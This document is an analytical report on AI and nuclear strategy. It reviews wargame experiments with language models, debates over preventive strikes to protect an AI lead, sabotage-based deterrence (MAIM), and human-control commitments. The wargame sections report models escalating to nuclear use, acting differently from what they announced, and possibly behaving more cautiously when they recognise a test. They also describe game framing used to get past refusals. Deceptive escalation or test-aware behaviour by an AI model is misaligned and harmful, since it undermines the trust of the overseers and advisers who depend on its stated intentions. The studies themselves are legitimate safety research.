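In these experiments, a written prompt gives the model a role, such as president or adviser, describes the crisis and lists the actions it may take. The model writes its reasons and picks an action. In longer games, a program works out the consequences and prompts the model again. Researchers score the actions by severity, often on a version of the "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. They also read the stated reasons, but these are weaker evidence than the choices, because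 a model can write a reason that did not influence its choice.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models. In each game, one model played the leaders of all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The prompt did not mention a simulation and told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. Even when the game began without a conflict, the models built up their armed forces, and none of them reliably de-escalated.

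GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that rewards helpful and harmless answers, used them in about 7 per cent. It once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The later training seems to make a large difference. But a base model also follows instructions less well, and a model choosing at random from the 27 actions would pick any given one 3.7 per cent of the time, so some of these attacks may have come from confusion.

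For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 people from government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia play a game in which 48 teams advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China. Teams simulated by language models played the same game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the weaker original wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The game had no nuclear options, so it is not evidence of how either group would treat a nuclear strike.

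### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in February 2026 in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each game was between two different models, except for three in which a model played against a copy of itself.

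On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw descriptions of the rungs but not their scores. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level moves also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three rungs more severe.

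| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |
| Reached the "tactical use" rung or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the strategic threat rung or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, by accident |
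| Action matched the announced intention | 72% | 50% | 75% |

At least one side reached the "tactical use" rung or higher in 95 per cent of the games. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, did little to restrain the models. But the 95 per cent figure overstates how often the models chose to use a nuclear weapon. Two of the rungs above "tactical use" are threats to destroy cities, so a model that jumped straight to such a threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon. The figure also seems to include accidents, since Payne's figures for GPT-5.2 include two all-out wars that it did not choose.

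No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, not even a symbolic gesture. Returning forces to their starting positions was the mildest action any model took, and it made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that whichever side acted more mildly lost territory under the rules, and the models had evidence of this from one turn to the next.

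GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games with and without a deadline. It reached the "tactical use" rung in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne attributes this to time pressure, and suspects that safety training gives the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a fixed limit. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. Only the scenarios with deadlines included messages to a leader that defeat meant the destruction of the regime or that an enemy strike was imminent, and either message could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even without a deadline.

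The models often didn't do what they had announced. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At nuclear levels, it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", and Payne calls the model "The Madman". But the prompt had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated those phrases when it played him. Payne replies that the models kept their distinct styles whichever leader they played, which is a fair answer about the overall pattern but not about the quotations.

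Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although considering this was suggested in the prompt.

In one scenario that dealt directly with pre-emption, the models were told that the enemy might launch within hours and that "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Gemini ordered an all-out attack by the fourth turn. By Gemini's account, the opponent was already using nuclear weapons, so the attack expanded a nuclear war rather than starting one. In another game, Claude began by pulling its forces back, explaining that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and that a mistake could cause the war it was trying to avoid. The scenario also assumed that a first strike would probably work, when making it work is the hardest part.

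Other scenarios set a rising power against a declining one, as in the theory of preventive war. In every one of these games, Payne found the argument for acting before the balance of power shifted. Claude, however, attributed the idea that "this opportunity may not come again" to the scenario. Although the models repeated the argument for preventive war, none launched an all-out attack in any of these games.

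### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios and asked eight models to recommend a response to each. They varied which real country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

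| Model | Recommended a nuclear threat | Recommended nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

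In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The most extreme option is to "Launch a nuclear first strike" before China destroys the rest. Gemini called this option disproportionate and recommended a nuclear threat instead.

For 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This matters if a model is used as an adviser, because an official who dislikes an answer can ask again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once ($1-0.8^5$). Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often.

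The country a model was advising affected its recommendations more than the wording of the prompt did. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to national survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. When advising China, some models cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

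Claude gave some of the least forceful advice on escalation in a crisis, but it advised against joining arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. All eight models almost always advised states without nuclear weapons not to build them.

### Why the results differ so much

In both studies, models differed from one another, readily made nuclear threats and rarely chose all-out war. The results seem to conflict on nuclear use, which appears in 95 per cent of Payne's games and under 2 per cent of the benchmark's answers. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, each containing many choices, while the benchmark's counts single answers. Payne lists 28 moves at the "tactical use" rung or above that had a following turn, and at most 42 more could have come on the games' final turns. The total is between 4 and 11 per cent of roughly 650 choices,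 and some of those moves were threats.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Touchent shows how far a task can push the results. In his experiment, nine models advise a fictional country on the last move of what the prompt calls an "academic game theory simulation". Their country alone has nuclear weapons, its leaders expect to win, and the enemy cannot retaliate. The prompt never mentions civilians. GPT-5.2, the only model version that all three studies tested, behaved very differently in each:

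| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real nuclear state | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a fictional superpower | 17% of its games, counting higher rungs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a fictional superpower | 100% of its games, counting higher rungs |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

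No single figure in this table measures GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons. In Touchent's game, launching is the winning move, and most people would also make it in a board game. He chose the game format because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike.

Even within that game, small changes to the prompt had large effects. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37 per cent. Touchent thinks the language mattered because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. That is plausible, but he could not inspect the training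 data, and five of the models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that this sensitivity makes calls to restrict such models in national security premature. They reran part of Rivera's game with one small model and found that adding fewer than 50 words, asking it to think about de-escalation, cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Nuclear attacks fell from about six in ten games to none. The result shows that a careful user can make a model more cautious, but a user who wants a forceful answer can change the prompt just as easily, and a hurried user may prompt one by accident.

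### From games to advice

A model may treat an exercise as a game and so have no reason to weigh deaths that don't count under the rules, which would make Payne's and Touchent's results too alarming. Payne's "State Alpha" and "State Beta" are obviously invented, and an experienced human player would also take risks with them that no president would take with real cities. A newer model might instead recognise a safety test and answer more cautiously than it would in ordinary work, which would make the benchmark's results too reassuring. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues measured how often models recognised a test.

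The list of actions also limits what a model can recommend. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the benchmark's questions, and models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers. In those answers, the models mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Real advisers can also ask for more information, consult allies or suggest a private message to the enemy.

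No state is known to have let a language model decide on nuclear use, and seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Language models are much more likely to be used for advice and planning. According to Rivera and colleagues, the US Defense Department was testing five language models for military planning in 2023. Elbaum and Panter expect that a staff officer will be able to give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it for ways to deter an attack. People could give such advice more weight than it deserves because of automation bias.

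Language models can also gain influence through planning games. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory that works for the US military, saw potential for building language models into a simulation tool the armed forces already use. If a model plays the enemy in such a game and never makes a concession, officers may come to believe that real enemies never do. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) urge the defence community to be cautious about adding AI to its wargames.

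### Testing for a first strike

None of these experiments puts a model in the position of the advisers of 1950 or of a state that thinks AI has exposed its rival's missiles. A direct test would describe peacetime or a crisis in which nobody has used a nuclear weapon, and a rival whose ability to retaliate is uncertain. The researcher would vary the chance that a strike would work, the expected deaths and the likelihood of a later war. A model that recommended a strike only when retaliation was impossible would pose a different danger from one that recommended a strike whenever its side was losing ground. The researcher should not tell the model to win, and should leave nuclear strikes out of some versions of the prompt to see if the model proposes one.

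There would also have to be many scenarios. Claude never recommended nuclear use in 29,580 answers about escalation. If those answers were independent, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 10,000. But they came from only 76 scenarios, and a model that avoids nuclear use in one version of a scenario will probably avoid it in the others. Counted by scenario, the results show only that Claude would probably recommend nuclear use in fewer than about 4 per cent of new scenarios of the same kind.

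Human experts should answer the same questions as the models, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in 15 per cent of crises is more reckless than the officials it would advise. Researchers should also test the complete system that an armed force plans to use, including its instructions, documents and tools, during ordinary staff work that gives no sign of being a test.

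The most useful experiment would measure how a model's advice affects people's decisions. Researchers could give some experienced officials a model's advice in a simulated crisis and give others none, then compare how many in each group favour striking first. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying how models' tendencies affect human decisions, but their benchmark measures only what the models recommend.

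## Whether a lead in AI would give a state reason to strike first

In 1950 the advocates of preventive war feared that the Soviet Union would soon match an American weapon that the world had seen work. A lead in AI is harder to measure, but some analysts think it could matter more, because it might remove the protection that nuclear weapons give to weaker states. If governments believed this, the state behind in AI would have as much reason to consider striking early as the state ahead.

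### From a lead to domination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his description of it as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Whoever held it could impose their will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

The argument that AI could produce such an advantage starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. AGI could do the work of a vast number of scientists and engineers. Some of that work would go into improving AI, which would speed up later improvements. The state that controlled the AGI would then turn its lead in research and production into weapons, some of which might defeat a nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*,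 think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month".

If AI let researchers make a decade of progress each year, the seven-month American lead that Pimpale estimates would equal almost six years of research at the old pace. But unless the leader stopped the rival, the rival's research would speed up in the same way seven months later, long before the leader could finish building the weapons for a first strike.

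Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over today's AI but not over AI that is only slightly less advanced. Rivals can keep the gap small, because catching up is easier than pushing ahead and AI companies cannot yet stop the best-resourced states from stealing their models. Recursive self-improvement might widen the gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

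Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem underlies the case for preventive war, doubts that AI will cause a decisive shift in power between nuclear states. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues, much as Lalwani and Winter-Levy do, that willingness to run nuclear risk can matter more than strength. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Invading it would be no safer if AI made the United States several times richer.

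Fearon admits that his argument fails if AI is assumed to be capable of anything. An AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat deterrence, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems. Without such an AI, a state would need both a long lead in AI and a way to disarm a nuclear rival or stop its missiles to gain a decisive advantage over it. Either capability would be hard to build and impossible to rehearse.

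### The leader's temptation

A state that was ahead could attack its rival's nuclear forces, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. It could instead attack the rival's AI programme to protect its lead. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the same collection, thinks this might appeal to a state that had developed AGI and was determined to stay ahead.

A state that leads in AI has a reason to strike soon only if it expects to lose its lead. If its government believed the boldest claims about AI, that a small lead will grow into a permanent one, it would do better to wait, since its position would keep improving. The temptation to strike is greatest for a government that thinks its lead is large enough to use but about to vanish, perhaps because a rival has just stolen its best model.

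Even then, the leading state would be attacking a nuclear power. In Powell's model, no shift in power justifies a war that destroys half of what is at stake, so the leading state would have to be nearly certain that its strike would prevent retaliation. Fearon expects few leaders to think a premeditated strike worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis, in which even a modest improvement in one side's ability to strike first could make both sides afraid to wait.

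### The laggard's temptation

The state that is behind in AI has the classic motive for preventive war, because it expects to grow weaker and cannot rely on the leading state's promises. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task) only for peaceful purposes. Mueller compares a state facing a decisive loss to Japan in 1941, which entered a disastrous war out of desperation.

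The lagging state would probably attack the leader's AI programme rather than its nuclear forces. This would be much easier than a disarming strike, but it would leave the leader with all its nuclear weapons and a strong reason to retaliate in some way.

The state that is behind can also steal the leading models or copy the published research, alternatives that Japan did not have. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely, expecting to put AI to use faster than the United States. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI that a private company had built.

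Russia has a much weaker AI industry than its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in its position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. But Russia's nuclear arsenal would protect it against an AI leader that could not destroy the arsenal or block a retaliatory strike. Preventive war would make sense only if Russian leaders expected to lose that protection and thought they could not restore it, for example by keeping more submarines at sea.

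### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing these temptations is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. They expect a major power to fear for its survival if a rival comes close to being the only one with superintelligence, and they cite Bertrand Russell as a precedent for the temptation to act before it is too late.

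They predict that states will respond by threatening to sabotage any such project, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres as a last resort. If every leading state knew that its rivals would do this, none would expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before its owner has attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but it is prevention, because the danger is a future shift in power.

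To make the threats less dangerous, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on the order in which sabotage would escalate, discuss which activities would provoke it, and open their projects to verification. States would also avoid hardening their data centres so much that rivals thought they were preparing to seek dominance. The arrangement would only have to last some years, until states could replace it with something more stable.

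Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than MAIM assumes. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (Modern War Institute) similarly objects that great powers may not recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotaging suspicious projects makes a mistaken intelligence report more dangerous.

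*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a power grid failure is obvious, whereas a company may hand over AI research to machines gradually, and if its engineers approved every step, it could deny that it had crossed the line.

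Sabotage may also fail as a threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that stops its programme to avoid sabotage gives up what sabotage would have destroyed. If the state is certain to lose the programme by stopping and has a 90 per cent chance of losing it by continuing, it does better to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the state down, make it spend heavily on protection, and push it towards less risky methods. The last point is the strongest, because a state that gave up only recursion would keep the rest of its AI industry, so it might lose much less by stopping than Rehman and his colleagues assume.

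Sabotage may not hold back AI indefinitely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips will gradually reduce the need for the huge data centres that make sabotage possible. If AI also made those data centres much harder to hack, rivals could stop a project only with missiles. A state might then start a war with a nuclear power by firing at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a dangerous model.

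Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage self-defence. The official American report on the bombing of Japan similarly called the building of a hostile force an overt act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja apply their argument only to a bid for total dominance, but a frightened rival would decide whether a project was such a bid, and any leading AI programme could look like one.

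MAIM is therefore more convincing as a forecast of what states will do than as a policy. States already spy on one another's AI projects and are likely to prepare ways of disrupting them. Even MIRI agrees that states will respond if a rival develops AI without limits. It is much less clear that announcing the threat of disruption would make a crisis safer.

### Why racing could raise nuclear risk

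Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a state's interest, partly because it makes nuclear war more likely. Racing states spend less effort on safety and have less time to negotiate or calm a crisis. They also have more reason to keep their work secret, which encourages each to assume the worst about the others.

They set out the choice as a game between two states. The table shows the value to one state of each outcome, first as supporters of racing see it and then after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have allowed for the extra dangers and the doubtful prize:

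| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original numbers, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the revised numbers, it gains nothing by racing if the rival holds back, but still does better by racing if the rival races. So even a slight suspicion that the rival will race makes racing the better choice.

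Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back. Suppose the rival would hold back with a probability of 0.2 if the state raced. Racing is then worth $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$ on average. Holding back is worth more only if it raises the rival's probability of restraint above $1.4/3 \approx 0.47$. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that unilateral restraint has to influence the rival quite strongly. Verification could help, as could a credible threat to penalise cheating.

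Two essays in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether faster AI progress is more dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects fast competition to lead to crises, including preventive attacks by states afraid of losing their deterrent. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so faster progress could be safer if governments can keep track of it. But she assumes moderate transparency, which a race tends to reduce, so Brundage's view is more plausible unless states agree on transparency first.

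### What has changed since 1945–1954

The argument for striking while ahead depended on conditions that an AI race would reproduce only in part:

| Feature | 1945–1954 | A lead in AI | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's nuclear weapons | None until 1949, then few | Hundreds or thousands for Russia and China | Much weaker |
| Length of the lead | Four years of monopoly, then years of superiority | Perhaps months | Less time to use it, but more reason to hurry |
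| Visibility | Large plants and a detectable bomb test | Visible data centres, hidden research | More fear, less confidence in a strike |
| Attacks short of war | Few that could have stopped the Soviet bomb | Cyberattack, sabotage, limited strikes | Stronger for sabotage, weaker for nuclear war |
| Who holds the technology | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder for a state to use its lead or give assurances |

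The largest difference from 1946 is that the rival now has nuclear weapons. An advocate of preventive war then could expect that no atomic bomb would fall on the United States. A state that attacked Russia or China today would have to expect to lose many cities if its plan failed. AI might reduce this difference if it ever made a disarming strike or near-perfect missile defence practical.

A lead of a few months could frighten a rival, even though it is too short for building thousands of new weapons. Brundage observes that the ideas and diplomacy that helped stabilise the Cold War took a long time to develop, while the situation in AI could change within weeks or months. Leaders might have to judge an unfamiliar danger before their advisers agreed on what it was.

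Because AI research is hard to observe, a state could attack on thin evidence, as Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts, but a hidden programme is also harder to destroy. Brundage notes that governments can estimate how much computing power a rival has, but cannot easily tell what the rival is doing with it. An attack that destroyed every known data centre might still leave the researchers and copies of their models, so in the earlier calculation it would have a low chance of preventing the later danger.

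Sabotage strengthens the case for acting early more than the other options do, because it seems to destroy so little. If it would destroy only 2 per cent of what is in dispute, then under Powell's condition it is worthwhile if it prevents a rise of just over 2 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning. A one-in-ten chance of causing a war that destroys half would raise the average loss to about 7 per cent, and the required shift to about 7 points. These figures overstate the case for sabotage, because Powell's model assumes that a war settles the dispute, while sabotage may only delay the rival. An attacker that overlooked this, or underestimated the risk of escalation, could start a major war while trying to avoid one.

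Private ownership makes it harder for a government to exploit a lead. The government might first have to take control of a company's models, which would be slow and would probably alarm its rivals. Private ownership also makes it harder for Washington to promise restraint, because it would have to answer for several competing companies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, expect commercial incentives to keep most breakthroughs public, though states could hide military work behind civilian work.

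These differences weaken the old argument for starting a nuclear war and strengthen the argument for sabotage. Nuclear war would then be more likely to come from a limited attack that escalated than from a deliberate plan like General Anderson's.

### When belief is enough

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is. A government that expects to lose its deterrent will try to save it, even if the government is wrong. Fearon gives an example from before the current AI race. American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seem to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo, though no American system could have stopped a full Russian attack.

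A frightened state could build more warheads, send more submarines to sea, or adopt launch on warning. Extra submarines are expensive but need not shorten the time leaders have to decide. Launch on warning is quicker to adopt but more dangerous. Suppose leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival will be able to disarm them within ten years, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then attack, which makes the risk of attack 3 per cent. If launch on warning adds a 0.2 per cent risk of accidental war each year, or about 2 per cent over the decade, it looks reasonable. But if the rival's true chance of gaining that ability is only 2 per cent, the risk of attack is 0.2 per cent, about a tenth of the risk that launch on warning adds.

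The rival might also respond to the higher alert by raising its own, which would seem to confirm the original fear.

Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. This advice is sensible, but the United States would find it hard to follow because AI companies and their investors have good reasons to make the technology sound as powerful as possible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also traces the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

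### Reassurance and verified limits

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States concentrate on being able to withstand a rival's advances, whoever reaches AGI first, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Another RAND study argues that a state that loses the race to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it managed AI's risks better. A government that believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second.

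Making data centres more resilient conflicts with part of MAIM, which relies on them staying vulnerable. Mueller points out that a state cannot maximise both its own protection and the reassurance its vulnerability gives rivals. Protecting power supplies and spreading work across several sites seems a reasonable compromise, since neither threatens anyone. Moving an entire leading project deep underground would look much more like preparing a bid for dominance.

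History suggests that reassurance also has to look fair to the state that is behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, while the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable. China would probably raise the same objection to an agreement that froze an American lead in AI.

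*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two forms an agreement could take. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting so far ahead in AI that it could dominate the others. A sovereignty guarantee would limit the use of AI against other states, whoever was ahead. A balance-of-power guarantee is better for a state that fears losing its deterrent, because it would prevent the shift in power that makes promises hard to believe. The leading state would find a sovereignty guarantee easier to accept, but might be strong enough to break it later.

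Either kind would require verification. Aarne and Petrie propose fitting AI chips with a processor that could report what the chip had done or enforce limits on what it did. Rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would shut down if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of new chips. If they tested one in a thousand and a cheating state had altered 1,000 chips, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip ($1-0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$). If the state had altered only ten, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

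This check would work fairly well against secretly training a leading model, because that would take a great many altered chips. It would be a poor defence against smuggling out a finished model, because a single altered chip might be enough. Aarne and Petrie would add controls on chip factories, a register of chips and data centres, and the efforts of national intelligence agencies. All of this would take years to negotiate and build, perhaps longer than the lead that prompted it would last.

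Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about verifying limits on AI itself, because civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware.

States could also limit the equipment that a disarming strike would need. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit or submarine-hunting drones at sea would be much easier to monitor than software. Limiting them would directly address a rival's fear of losing its deterrent, and inspectors could check the limit without examining anyone's AI models.

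## What human control of nuclear weapons requires

It is harder to check what software does inside a rival's command network than to count interceptors in orbit. Instead of verification, nuclear states have mostly offered promises that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. These promises cover different things, and a state can fully keep some of them while AI shapes almost everything its leader sees.

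### The commitments so far

| Date | Who | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Political promise |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Carrying out a president's decision | Statement of policy in an American law |
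| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | NC3 as a whole | Not binding |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to the US treasury secretary | "Major military actions" | Spoken account only |

The three Western states promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Like US Strategic Command's promise, this covers warning and advice as well as the launch itself. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*.

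That November, China agreed to a narrower statement that did not mention warning or advice. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) adds that the agreement did not come from any fear that either country was about to give AI control of its weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued it as a sign that two rivals could still manage risks together.

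A month later, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. The clause is law, but it sets no penalty, and what counts as compromising a safeguard is open to dispute. Congress was more exact in the act for fiscal year 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, it wrote into the permanent legal code that the air force must deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles, a number that is easy to check.

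The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of NC3, including any part that uses AI, and urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear state supported it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

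The opponents did not reject human control as such. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) explains that the three Western states objected because the text ignored how AI could improve NC3, and that China abstained for similar reasons. The objection is accurate, since the Assembly mentioned AI's benefits only for disarmament and reducing nuclear risk. But it is a weak reason to vote against a demand so close to the three states' own policy. Pakistan thought the text overlooked dangers outside NC3 and differences in how states run their systems.

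The American vote also fits a wider change of policy. The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against its successor in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology.

Russia's position is the least clear of the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* counts it among the states that have affirmed human control in some form, but the General Assembly quoted affirmations by the other four and not by Russia. Russian diplomats argued that the Assembly should not discuss the matter until the nuclear states had done so among themselves. Russia may also still have Perimeter,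 which would make it harder for Russia to explain exactly what its people control.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Both steps are practical, but neither limits what either side may automate.

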